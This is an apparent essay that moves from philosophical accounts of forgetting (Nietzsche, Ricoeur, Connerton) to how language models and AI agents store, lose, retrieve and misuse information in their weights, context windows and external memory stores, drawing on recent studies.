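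Nietzsche thinks that how much of the past people can bear depends on their "plastic force", the power to absorb what has happened to them, heal wounds and replace what they have lost. People with very little can "bleed to death" from one small injustice, while others recover almost at once from terrible accidents or from their own wicked acts. The strongest person imaginable could take in any amount of history without harm, because they would use what they could and forget the rest. On this account, no amount of memory is too much in itself, so Nietzsche is weak support for the view that an AI system becomes less humanlike simply because its memory grows.

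Nietzsche's subject is also narrower than it may seem. Ricoeur points out in *Memory, History, Forgetting* (2000) that Nietzsche is attacking the historical culture of his time, which he contrasts with life rather than with memory. An educated German who stopped brooding on the Greeks would become more "unhistorical" in this sense, even if he still remembered everything from his own life.

### A power that shuts the doors

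Thirteen years later, in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche gave forgetting a more definite role. In the Standard Ebooks translation of the *Second Essay*, he calls it an active power, not mere inertia. He compares it to digestion, because it lets us absorb experiences as the body absorbs food, mostly without our noticing. It brings about "the temporary shutting of the doors and windows of consciousness", which leaves some quiet for new things, and above all for foresight and planning. He says that a man who has lost this power is like a dyspeptic and can never be finished with anything.

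Nothing in this passage requires memories to be erased. Digested food is still in the body, and doors that shut temporarily will open again. On Frise's analysis, some of what Nietzsche describes isn't forgetting, because it never reached consciousness and the person never learned it. The rest is inaccessible for a while, or merely out of mind.

Nietzsche treats promising as the counterweight to forgetting. A promise has to survive whatever new circumstances arise between saying "I will" and doing it. He calls what preserves it a memory of the will, an active refusal to let go of something once willed. People who promise must also be able to think causally, see distant events as if they were present, calculate, and make themselves predictable even to themselves. He believes that societies produced this memory through cruelty, on the principle that only what never stops hurting stays in the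 mind. After centuries of stoning and breaking on the wheel, he thinks, people could retain "five or six 'I will nots'". He illustrates this with old German punishments, but they don't show that punishment improved anyone's memory.

Both texts give only limited support to the claim that forgetting makes us human. In the 1874 essay, animals are the best at forgetting, and a person "first become[s] a person" by using the past for life. In the *Genealogy*, a forgetful animal becomes human by learning to promise. *What is ‘Active’ Forgetting in Nietzsche’s Genealogy II, 1?* opposes the reading on which active forgetting is only a relic of animal psychology. That seems right, since active forgetting makes room for foresight, which Nietzsche counts among the nobler functions, but memory is still the ability that the animal newly acquires in becoming human.

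### Traces destroyed and memories in reserve

The French philosopher Ricoeur distinguishes two kinds of deep forgetting. The first is the erasure of traces, which he divides into written documents, changes in the brain, and the impressions that events leave in the mind. He notes that documents and brain traces are physical and so can be altered or destroyed. The second kind of forgetting is a reserve, in which memories persist outside consciousness and can return.

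Ricoeur's evidence for the reserve is recognition. A face or a scene comes back after years, and the person exclaims, "That's her!" Ricoeur calls this a small miracle. He infers that the memory must have survived, and that people forget less than they think or fear. He cites Henri Bergson, who held that images of the past survive by themselves, and Sigmund Freud, who was convinced that nothing once experienced is ever destroyed. Recognition is good evidence that some memories survive for a long time without our being aware of them, but it is not evidence either way about memories that never come back. Ricoeur accepts that human beings are in no position to decide whether forgetting ultimately destroys or preserves.

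Ricoeur's reserve includes habits, grammar and the rules of calculation, which people can call on whenever they like, so being in reserve is not quite the same as being inaccessible. A Frenchwoman eating lunch in silence has French grammar in reserve, but nobody would say that she has forgotten it. Because Ricoeur uses "forgetting" this broadly, he can agree with Martin Heidegger that forgetting makes remembering possible. It is true that people can recall only what is not already before their minds, but a file that nobody has opened this week also meets that condition.

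Ricoeur also discusses blocked memory, which complicates the idea that forgetting frees people to act. Freud observed that some patients repeat an experience instead of remembering it. Suppose a cook's first restaurant failed because her business partner cheated her, and she has repressed the memory. If Freud is right, it may lead her to choose the same sort of partner again, and she would be freer if she remembered.

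Ricoeur argues against the *Genealogy* that a memory arrives as an event, whereas forgetting is a state that people notice only afterwards. He thinks we know of Nietzsche's active power of forgetting only through the memory that suspends it, as when someone keeps a promise. He therefore doubts that there is a happy forgetting to match happy memory. But he considers some milder possibilities, including the anthropologist Marc Augé's account of African rituals. In states of possession, people forget the present to return to the past. In games of role reversal, they suspend both past and future, and in initiations, they forget the past to begin again. In Augé's description, people in these rituals seem to set part of their lives aside for an occasion, which may have lasting effects without anyone losing a memory.

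### Amnesty and other commands to forget

In 403 BC, after the Athenian democrats defeated the oligarchs known as the Thirty Tyrants, a decree forbade anyone to recall the misfortunes of the civil war, and each citizen swore not to do so. With the Edict of Nantes, Henry IV of France ordered that the memory of the recent religious wars should "remain extinguished and dormant as something that has not occurred". He banned prosecutions and told his subjects not to reproach one another with the past.

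Amnesties can control what people say and what courts do, so they produce disregard rather than forgetting. An Athenian who kept the amnesty oath had to remember what he had sworn not to mention. Ricoeur accepts that amnesties are useful as an urgent social therapy that limits revenge. But he objects that they remove from official memory the examples that might protect people from repeating old crimes, and force competing memories out of public view. He describes how France after 1944 celebrated the Liberation and the Resistance while saying little about the collaborationist Vichy regime, until the film *The Sorrow and the Pity* brought back what people had left unsaid. The historian Henry Rousso argues that an obsession with the period followed.

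Ricoeur concludes that there can be no duty to forget. In *The Importance of Forgetting*, Basu considers a related worry, that people cannot be required to forget because they cannot control it, and argues that this worry can be answered. For Basu, the harder challenge is that technology threatens forgetting itself. Ricoeur and Basu disagree less than their wording suggests, because Basu counts siloing as forgetting, and siloing is a form of disregard, which people can largely control.

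### Seven types, and the one that makes a new identity

In *Seven types of forgetting*, Connerton (2008) set out to correct the assumption that remembering is usually a virtue and forgetting always a failing. The examples below come from his interview with Kastner and colleagues. The distinction between erasure, inaccessibility and disregard, applied in the last column, is not Connerton's.

| Type | Example | What it involves |
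|---|---|---|
| Repressive erasure | Forgetting under twentieth-century dictatorships | Disregard under threat, or erasure if the records and witnesses are gone |
| Prescriptive forgetting | The treaty of Westphalia (1648), which told enemies to forgive and forget | Disregard |
| Forgetting that helps to form a new identity | Saint Augustine after his conversion | Disregard or inaccessibility |
| Structural amnesia | Pedigrees that omit ancestors on the mother's side | Later generations never learn the names |
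| Annulment | Rabelais's Gargantua, who sneezes out his useless learning | Erasure in the story, usually disregard in life |
| Planned obsolescence | Markets that depend on rapid turnover | Mostly disregard |
| Humiliated silence | Germans who threw themselves into rebuilding after 1945 | Disregard |

Connerton places Nietzsche, as a critic of too much information, under annulment, one of his seven types of forgetting. In reply, Singer and Conway (2008) suggested in *Should we forget forgetting?* that all seven types are differences in how accessible memories are within a larger store, and that emotion, meaning and present goals affect which memories people can reach. This view fits Augustine's account of memory better than it fits the burning of an archive, after which the records no longer exist.

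The forgetting that helps to form a new identity matters most here. Augustine is a strange example of it, because in the *Confessions* he dwells at length on his earlier life, from the pears he stole as a boy to the woman he lived with. He became a different man by giving his past a new meaning, which is closer to what Nietzsche called plastic force than to forgetting. Other converts may find it unbearable to revisit their past in this way, and for some the greater difficulty will be what other people remember. Dorri and Zwick describe mutual forgetting as a safety net, because both parties can assume that not every detail will come up again.

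Walker (2023), in *A Phenomenology of Forgetting*, argues that a coherent sense of self requires having forgotten some of what does not fit it. For example, someone who thinks of herself as especially generous has to remember giving up her seat on the bus, but she must also have forgotten the times she ignored homeless people asking for change. Otherwise she could not see herself as generous "without qualification". Walker also argues that forgetting maintains what people care about by discarding what they don't, and that what they forget shapes what they care about next.

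Disregard would not work here, because a woman who knew about the homeless people and chose to leave them out of her view of herself would be deceiving herself, and might be unable to keep it up. But the example doesn't show that a self has to be free of qualifications. "I'm generous with friends and mean with strangers" is a coherent thing to think about oneself, and it is probably more stable, since no reminder can upset it. Walker accepts that successful forgetting sometimes means getting the past wrong. So forgetting may sustain the flattering selves many people have, but people can also have accurate ones.

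### The argument from action

These writers differ a good deal, but an argument along the following lines runs through much of what they say.

1. To act, a person must leave most of the past out of account.
2. Nobody could do this if the whole past remained present.
3. Only forgetting keeps the past from remaining present.
4. So nobody can act without forgetting.

The first premise requires only disregard. When the cook opens a second restaurant, she must not let the memory of bankruptcy stop her from signing the lease, but she should still remember what the rent was last time. If the memory were erased, she would find it easier to sign but would be much more likely to fail again. If it were inaccessible, she would face the same risk until she could recall it.

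The second premise is plausible if "present" means in mind and exerting some force, but false if it means stored. Ricoeur's reserve consists of memories that are stored but not in mind, and people with HSAM can go to work in the morning even though they could describe thousands of other mornings. The amount a person has stored therefore matters at this step only insofar as it increases the number of memories that could come to mind.

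The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Erasing a memory would keep the past from remaining present, but so would being temporarily unable to recall it or being absorbed in the task. Neither Nietzsche nor Ricoeur gives a reason to think that information has to be destroyed before someone can act.

Even if forgetting is a condition of action, that does not make it part of human identity, just as chess players' need for a lamp does not make the lamp part of chess. A defender would have to add that forgetting is also an element of action. Nietzsche's lover comes closest to supporting this, since his passion consists largely in ignoring everything else, but disregarding something is different from forgetting it.

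### Memories that arrive uninvited

One could object that a person can't disregard a memory until she has recalled it. A cook pricing a menu might smell burnt sugar and remember the evening the bailiffs came. She can choose to ignore the memory, but it has already interrupted her and perhaps frightened her. If this happened every few seconds, she would spend her days dismissing memories and never finish the menu.

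She could not solve the problem by deciding in advance which memories to dismiss, because deciding is itself an action and so, by the first premise, requires her to ignore most of her past. If she could do that only by making an earlier decision, she would need another before that one, and could never begin. At some point, something other than her own choice has to keep memories away. Nietzsche describes this as closing the doors and windows of consciousness. Jill Price, whose memories came back whenever she saw a date on television, shows how tiring life can be when this process works poorly, and the modest results of the think/no-think experiments suggest that effort alone can't replace it.

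This refutes the idea that people could get by on deliberate disregard, but it doesn't prove that they need to forget. A person can be free of unwanted thoughts of an event and still be able to recall it at will. The cook might go for months without thinking of the bailiffs and then describe that evening in full to her accountant. On Frise's analysis she has forgotten nothing, because she could recall it as soon as she meant to. She needs protection from intrusive memories, and losing access to them is only one way of getting it.

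A defender might reply that human beings can't have this protection without a good deal of real forgetting. The smell that reminds her of the bailiffs when she doesn't want to think about them could also help her recall them on purpose, so a brain that weakened one connection would probably weaken the other. This may well be true. Forgetting would then be practically indispensable to creatures with brains like ours, but a different kind of mind might still be able to keep every memory without being disturbed by them.

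### An agent that has to look things up

An AI agent seems to be such a mind in this respect if all its records are in an external store and have no effect until it looks them up. It needs no effort to keep records it hasn't looked up out of its decisions, so the third premise is false of it.

Engineers nevertheless talk of "active forgetting", but they mean something quite different from Nietzsche. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) defines it as intentionally removing or invalidating particular contents, and describes a system that trains a separate memory manager to decide when to issue a delete command. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) sorts such methods by whether they select records by age, by how often the agent has used them, or by how important they seem. There may be good reasons to delete records, such as errors in them, but if a record can't enter the agent's mind until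 the agent retrieves it, deleting it isn't necessary to keep the agent's mind clear.

The case is different if separate software chooses the records and puts them into the model's context window. The model then receives records it did not request, and it has to disregard text that is already in its input.

A model also cannot operate without using its own weights. Öhman (2025), in *Wherever there is AI there is memory*, argues that a trained model's past acts through its architecture rather than being retrieved, much as muscle memory carries the results of practice without recalling any particular session. He fears a "tyranny of the past" if judges come to rely on such systems, because a machine composed of past data would then interpret past rulings. He would object even if the machine were unbiased and more accurate than the judges, since he thinks each generation should make its own decisions.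 This is rather like Nietzsche's complaint about his contemporaries, though a model's weights also contain the equivalent of the grammar and arithmetic in Ricoeur's reserve, which it needs to do anything.

Keeping a promise is harder for an agent that remembers only by looking things up. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* defines an agent's memory as persistent state with consequences for its later decisions, commitments and identity. A stored commitment has no such consequences unless the agent thinks to check it. Suppose the agent agrees on Monday not to contact a client before Friday, and on Wednesday a new task gives it a reason to write to her. The record of the promise may be perfect, but the agent will break the promise unless something brings up the record without the agent looking for it. Its designers would have to put the promise into the context window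 every time.

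## How much a model keeps in its weights and its context window

If an agent's designers put its promise into the context window every time, the agent will receive the promise but may still not act on it, because a language model can fail to use information that it demonstrably has. This happens with information in the weights as well as in the context window, though the weights keep only a small part of what the model has read.

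### What training leaves in the weights

During training, a model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The only trace of the passage is a small change to billions of numbers, which later passages change again. A sentence that resembles thousands of others reinforces the changes they made, so the model retains grammar and common facts. A telephone number that appears once causes a single small change, which later passages can easily cancel.

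It is hard to measure how much of a text a model has memorized, because a good model can also complete text it has never seen. A model that correctly gives the 31 digits of 2 to the power of 100 may have calculated them. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, address this by measuring compression. A model that gives a text probability p can be used to encode it in about −log₂ p bits, so better predictions mean shorter codes. They count a text as memorized to the extent that the model encodes it in fewer bits than a reference model, which represents general knowledge of such texts.

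To find the most a model can hold, researchers trained small models on data with no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token carried log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits and a sequence 704 bits. The models memorized small collections completely, but as the collections grew, the total amount memorized stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) reached 25.1 million bits, or about 35,700 sequences. That is about 3.65 bits per parameter, and the overall estimate was about 3.6. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 hardly increased the amount a model could memorize.

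This figure varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in its own models. Both figures are lower bounds, since a better training method might get a model to store more.

Even at the higher figure of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold only 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of this size on 15 trillion tokens, about 520 for every bit of capacity. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 60 terabytes of text, nearly 17,000 times what the weights could hold. Morris and colleagues put the same data at only about 7 terabytes on disk, which is still about 2,000 times what the weights could hold.

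When the researchers trained models on ordinary text instead of random tokens, the models began to predict unseen text better once the data exceeded their capacity. One theory they mention is that a model without room to store every passage separately has to share information between passages, which leads it to general patterns. A model that never had room for the passages has not forgotten them, so this result doesn't show that thinking requires forgetting.

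### Books that models have memorized

Some texts do stay in a model's weights almost word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50, repeating this about every ten characters through the book. They counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least 0.1 per cent. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 80 per cent would produce the whole passage only 0.0014 per cent of the time.

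Most of the models had memorized little or nothing of most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Starting from a few words of the opening chapter, it reproduced the 304 pages of *Harry Potter* almost verbatim. The same model had memorized less than half a per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta.

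A model can memorize a few books even if its overall capacity is small. If much larger models also store 3.6 bits per parameter, one with 70 billion parameters could hold 31.5 gigabytes. That would be enough for over 100,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*, if the model stored nothing else.

Models memorize some books more than others largely because of repetition. Every time a sentence comes up in training, it pushes the weights in the same direction, so a passage that thousands of web pages quote has far more influence than one that appears once. Phi 4, whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books, could still complete lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama that one of the tested books quotes. Large models from several companies had memorized the same famous passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. But repetition is probably not the only factor,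 and Cooper and colleagues say that why models memorize particular texts is not fully understood. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized about 49 per cent of *The Alchemist*, while Qwen 2.5 72B, which is about the same size, had memorized only about 6 per cent.

How much a model appears to have memorized also depends on the cue. Llama 3.1 70B could complete passages covering about 12.5 per cent of *Beloved* when given 50 tokens, and nearly 80 per cent when given 800. With a novel published after its training, longer openings helped it complete only the copyright notice, so better guessing alone doesn't explain the increase. Most of *Beloved* was therefore in the weights but couldn't be retrieved with a short cue, like the words that Tulving and Pearlstone's students could recall only when shown the category names.

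### Facts that a model has but cannot produce

Models can also store a fact but fail to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the text that leads up to the fact and had it complete the statement or answer a question about it. They then asked for the fact without this help, in two wordings and in both directions. A model might have stored the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, for example, but fail when asked which band played its first gig there.

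By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but they could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without "thinking", meaning here writing out reasoning before answering. Across the models, thinking recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. Calderon and colleagues compare this to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four of the others. A model with an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each test would be scored as storing 99 per cent of the facts but knowing only 66 per cent. But the actual failures followed a pattern. Models did worse on questions asked in the reverse direction, yet in multiple-choice tests they recognized the answers to those questions as well as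 any others. They had also stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones but were much worse at recalling them. So some of these facts do seem to be inaccessible rather than missing.

### A sense in which the context window is lossless

A model doesn't have to compress its context window into the weights. It works on the text directly, by means of attention. For each token, the model computes a query, a list of numbers that it compares with a key for that token and every earlier one. A good match gives a high score, s. The model turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

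share of a token = e^s for that token / sum of e^s for all the tokens

The model then averages a third set of numbers, the values, which carry the tokens' content, weighting each token's values by that token's share of the total. A large model does this many times in parallel in each of its layers.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts almost never leave a standard transformer in the same internal state. If the initial weights are random and training consists of a finite number of ordinary steps, then with probability one any two different texts produce different states at their last token. In principle, the state is therefore enough to identify which text the model read. Averaging, by contrast, usually loses information, since two numbers with an average of 5 could be 4 and 6 or 1 and 9.

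The proof relies on how smoothly the states depend on the weights. For any two texts, the distance between their final states is a function of the weights. A function this smooth is either zero for every setting of the weights or zero only on a set of settings with no volume, just as a curve drawn on paper has no area. The researchers construct one setting where the distance isn't zero, which rules out the first possibility. Random initial weights therefore have no chance of falling in the zero-volume set, and ordinary training steps can't move them into it.

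A search of 100,000 texts, or about 5 billion pairs, found no two that produced the same internal state in any of the six models tested. A separate method recovered every token of 100 short prompts from the internal states of GPT-2 Small by trying candidates for each token in turn until one produced the observed state.

The theorem is about exact numbers, but computers round them. The last state of Llama 3.1 8B consists of 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 65,536 bits, while identifying one token from its vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. There are therefore more possible texts of 3,900 tokens than possible last states, so some of those texts must share a last state, and the model accepts texts more than thirty times as long. The recovery method avoids this problem because it uses the states at every position, so each new token adds another 65,536 bits.

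Taken together, a model's internal states are lossless in an exact sense, since the text could in principle be recovered from them. This holds only for text in the context window. If an application has replaced a conversation with a summary, only the summary can be recovered. Recoverable information can still be hard to use. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that only one text could have produced a given set of states, but that computing it efficiently is difficult. A model answering a question has to find what it needs in one pass per token, and it may fail.

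### Where an item stands and what stands near it

An item's position in a list affects how well a model recalls it. Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, gave GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion parameters, lists of facts such as "Paul has a guitar" and tested its recall of each. It did best on facts near the beginning and end of a list and worst on those in the middle. People who memorize lists of words show the same U-shaped curve.

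The text between the list and the question also affected recall. When that text was "Humpty Dumpty" repeated, recall declined slowly as the repetitions increased. New facts reduced recall more, especially facts about the same people, even though they didn't contradict the old ones. This resembles interference in human memory. Janik argues that models learn these patterns from human writing, which reflects how human memory works, and that the transformer's design alone does not produce them. But GPT-J is an old model, and similar curves in models and people can have different causes.

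Human forgetting curves also measure forgetting over time, which has no direct counterpart in a context window. Ebbinghaus forgot most of the syllables he had memorized while he was doing other things. If the same model resumes a conversation after a month, it is in exactly the position it was in before. Only additional text can make an item in the window harder to recall.

### Old values that displace the current one

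Interference is strongest when the same item keeps changing. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, gave models a stream in which 46 categories, such as "visual art", each received between 3 and 400 values in turn, then asked for the latest value of each. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of values, so going from 10 to 100 values lowered it about as much as going from 4 to 40. Most wrong answers were earlier values of the same category, except under the heaviest interference.

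Accuracy fell in the same way when the stream stayed the same but the models had to track more of its categories, so the length of the text was not the cause. Llama 4 Maverick was nearly perfect with two categories and scored below 5 per cent with all 46. Telling models to forget the earlier values of a category improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and errors then clustered on the values just before the instruction. People can use such instructions to reduce interference, and Wang and Sun cite earlier research in which human recall levelled off as outdated items accumulated. But they did not test people on these very long streams, so the comparison is loose.

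Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, asked 39 models for either the first or the latest value given for a category. When each category had appeared 300 times, the models gave the right first value about 25 per cent of the time and the right latest value about 3 per cent of the time. Every model resisted interference better when asked for the first value. In human experiments of this kind, new material usually disrupts old material more than the reverse, although this depends on the design. The models' advantage on first values was very large for OpenAI's o1 but slight for Claude 4.5 Opus, so using attention does not inevitably produce a strong bias towards early values.

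Newer models have largely solved the simplest version of the problem. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, report that GPT-4o gave an old value on 32 of 36 prompts that each contained 256 old values, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. Newer models still make mistakes with more complicated records. Given logs of 2,048 operations that moved items between 16 slots, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about the current state, and Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18. Both got all 40 right when they received the final state directly. These mistakes are only partly a failure of memory, since a person with the complete log on paper would also have to work through thousands of steps.

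The experiments on smaller models reveal more about memory because the researchers could look inside the models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to read the current value from a model's internal state at the moment of answering. When Qwen2.5-7B answered with an old value, the probe still gave the correct one an average probability of about 85 per cent, out of 21 candidates. The theorem about internal states already implies that a powerful enough decoder could find the value, but the probe results show that a very simple one can, even when the model answers wrongly.

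Guo and colleagues explain this as competition for attention. In a simplified one-layer model, the probability of giving a value equals its share of attention. Suppose the current value's score is 2 points higher than each old value's. Since e² is about 7.39, the current value's share against a single old value is 7.39/8.39, or 88 per cent. Against 10 old values it is 7.39/17.39, or 42 per cent, and against 100 it is 7 per cent. The current value's score stays the same, but its share falls because the combined weight of the old values grows.

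*Learning to Forget* (2026) describes standard attention as having no mechanism for selectively inhibiting entries, since every entry takes part in every calculation. That is true, but an entry's share can be so small that it makes no practical difference. In the example, the current value would keep its 88 per cent share against 100 old values if its score were about 6.6 points higher than theirs instead of 2. The old values would then have little effect on the output, even though nobody had deleted them.

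Guo and colleagues tested the explanation by raising the attention scores of the current value and lowering those of the old ones, without retraining. Accuracy rose from 42 to 89 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 5 to 81 per cent in Mistral 7B. Accuracy hardly changed in Qwen2.5-14B, where a less flexible version of the method corrected only 13 of the 491 errors in which the model gave an old value. A written reminder of the current value raised that model's accuracy to almost 99 per cent. The method is not a general solution because the software had to identify the right value beforehand, but the results show that in several models the information was available and that changing the attention scores was enough to retrieve it.

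### Mistakes that people don't make

Models do much better than people on short lists, but their errors suggest that they have a different kind of memory rather than the same kind with a higher limit. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, which compared models with 50 people, the models made almost no mistakes until the researchers induced some. When told to imitate people with limited memories, the models typically repeated a whole string of digits with one or two changed in the middle. The models' wrong answers had the right number of digits 87 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people's.

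After getting one digit wrong, people also got the next one wrong 71 per cent of the time. The figure was 56 per cent for models imitating people, and 94 per cent for models that had to answer from a few short notes, which often ended the sequence early. Showing GPT-5.4 real people's answers made its scores more humanlike on the same task, but examples from one task didn't help with another. These errors are better evidence of how well models can imitate forgetting than of how they forget when they aren't imitating people. The interference experiments are better evidence of the second, and the usual error in them, giving an outdated answer, is one that people make too. Someone who has moved house may well give the old address, but is unlikely to give one from several moves ago while reading a page with the new address at the bottom.

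### Present but not recalled

"Forgotten" is a misleading word for most of what a model loses in training, because a sentence that appeared once among trillions of tokens may never have left a usable trace. Later training probably overwrote some traces that did form, which would be erasure. Other facts are stored but inaccessible, such as those a model can produce only after thinking, or a current address that a probe can read while the model gives the old one.

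The argument about identity requires machine memory to be lossless. The weights clearly aren't. The context window is lossless while the text stays in it, but only in the sense that the information is present. If remembering something means being able to produce it when it's needed, a model can forget information that is still in its context window. An important difference from human forgetting is that someone else can open the log and read the right answer.

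A system with a longer record does not always remember more. A model that has seen four addresses for a client will usually give the latest, but the same model may get it wrong after seeing four hundred, even though nothing is missing from its record. This affects the argument that a growing memory leads to a less humanlike way of persisting, because that argument assumes that a system remembers more as its record grows.

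## What agents keep, lose and misuse in external memory stores

An agent that uses an external store has to write the right things into it, find them again and act on them. The store looks like a better candidate for perfect memory than a model's weights or context window because a file can stay the same for decades, but the agent can still fail at any of these steps. Suppose a user tells her AI assistant in March that she has become vegetarian. In September, while planning a trip to Lisbon, she mentions that she now eats fish. When she asks for a restaurant in October, the assistant gets her diet wrong and recommends one that serves no fish, even though the company's servers still hold all three conversations in full.

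### From transcript to answer

The transcript is lossless as long as the company keeps it. But the transcript alone doesn't help the assistant, because each session starts with a fresh context window, and years of conversation might not fit into one. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* divides the work of managing memory into formation, evolution and retrieval. Formation means selecting what is likely to be useful instead of storing the whole history verbatim. Evolution means merging entries, resolving conflicts between them and discarding those of little use. Retrieval means finding the entries relevant to the current task.

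In September, before anyone has asked about restaurants, the assistant has to decide whether to record a passing remark about fish. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) treats this as a kind of prediction about what will be useful later. If the assistant writes nothing, the March note stays in the store and is now wrong. If it writes "eats fish", it may drop a condition the user attached, such as that she does so only when travelling.

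Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, measured how much can be lost when a model rewrites conversations for storage. In their system, a small language model converted each turn of a conversation into linked entries about people, places, preferences and so on. A simpler system kept the turns as raw text and retrieved the five most similar to each question. On 56 questions about something the assistant itself had said, a model acting as judge marked 51 of the raw-text system's answers correct, but only 34 of the other system's. Rusu and colleagues suggest that the entries lose the wording on which such questions depend. A stronger model might have written better entries.

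Keeping the raw text was not enough either. The simpler system correctly answered only 59 per cent of 78 questions about facts that had changed between conversations, as our user's diet did, although the stored conversations contained every answer.

If the assistant does write a new note and keeps the old one, it has to work out which is current. If it overwrites the old one, it can't say when she stopped being vegetarian. Some software merges notes automatically by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Rusu and colleagues' system treats two entries as the same if their similarity exceeds 0.92, where 1 is a perfect match. A rule like this could mistake a note that someone eats fish for a duplicate of a note that she doesn't, because both are about the same thing.

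The assistant also has to read what it has stored. In one of Anthropic's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read its memory files before answering less than half the time, while the newer Sonnet 5 did so nine times in ten. Telling Sonnet 4.6 to read the files first and to test its guesses about past mistakes nearly doubled its score. When an agent does search its memory, a note's similarity to the question is a poor guide to whether the note is still true, because the March note is as relevant to a question about restaurants as the September one.

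Software can load notes at the start of every session so that the agent doesn't have to search for them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file. Claude sees anything further down only if it opens the file, and a mistake near the top is loaded into every session. Even with the right note in its context window, a model may give an outdated answer, for example when old values interfere with its recall of the current one.

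### When memory is worse than none

An agent that keeps every note can do worse than one with no notes at all. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) showed this in *TEPA* with a simulated agent that repeatedly had to choose the right tool for a task. The right choice later changed, but what the agent could see stayed much the same. They ran 50 versions of the test, each with 160 tasks. While the old answers were wrong, an agent with append-only memory, which keeps every entry in use, had a success rate of 0.210. The rate was 0.309 for an agent without memory and 0.950 for one with TEPA, which retires entries that new evidence contradicts.

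Zhou and colleagues express the harm as a pollution index:

pollution = (no memory − method) / no memory

For append-only memory this is (0.309 − 0.210)/0.309, or about 0.32. The agent had about a third fewer successes with its old notes than it would have had without any.

The agents in this test were deterministic executors, programs that always do the same thing given the same memory, and not language models. This isolates the effect of the memory rule, but the 0.950 result doesn't estimate how well a chatbot would do. Most of TEPA's failures came in the first few tasks after the change, before it had enough evidence to retire the old entry. After that, the executor got everything right automatically.

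TEPA files each entry under a key, such as "diet", with a value, such as "vegetarian". It counts the observations that support the entry (s) and those that conflict with it (f), and estimates the entry's reliability as

q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA retires an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. An entry with ten supporting observations has a q of 11/12, or 0.92, and it would take 25 contradictions to bring that below 0.3. TEPA therefore has a second, faster test, which retires an entry if its recent success rate falls below 0.34 once there are at least three outcomes. Retired entries go into an archive that ordinary searches leave out. This makes them inaccessible to the agent but doesn't erase them, and they can come back into use if the evidence changes again.

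Overwriting old entries did no better than append-only memory here, because the overwriting system stored only successful attempts, so an agent that kept failing had nothing new to write. Overwriting did help when a real language model, DeepSeek-v4-Flash, answered questions about facts that the text stated outright. Overwriting and TEPA both scored 0.890, against 0.583 for append-only memory. So if our user says plainly that she eats fish, overwriting the old note is enough. TEPA has an advantage when the agent has to infer the change, for instance from several restaurants she has turned down. On questions that required combining several facts, TEPA scored only 0.040.

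Another test, also with deterministic executors, is closer to the diet example because users' preferences change. After the preferences had reversed, append-only memory scored 0.138 and no memory scored 0.837, a pollution index of about 0.84. A version of TEPA that tries out entries before relying on them scored 0.872. Over the whole test, though, that version was statistically indistinguishable from having no memory. Retiring old preferences prevented the harm, but remembering preferences had little benefit in this test.

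Zhou and colleagues also give a simple condition for when memory does more harm than good. If an agent retrieves an outdated note 80 per cent of the time and follows it in half of those cases, the note causes a mistake 40 per cent of the time. The agent's other notes must prevent at least as many mistakes for the store to be worth having.

### Choosing what to write down

Anthropic's experiments with the video game Pokémon Red show how much agents differ in what they keep. Each model could read and write notes in a folder. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. Claude Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus a summary file, and had won four badges.

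Sonnet 3.7 wrote a file for every battle, every item it picked up and every character it met. The files went out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its time on them. At one point it started a fourth main folder, then spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move in the game. Fable 5 recorded only what the game would not show it again, such as plans, routes and rules it had worked out. It did not write down how much money it had, because that was on the screen.

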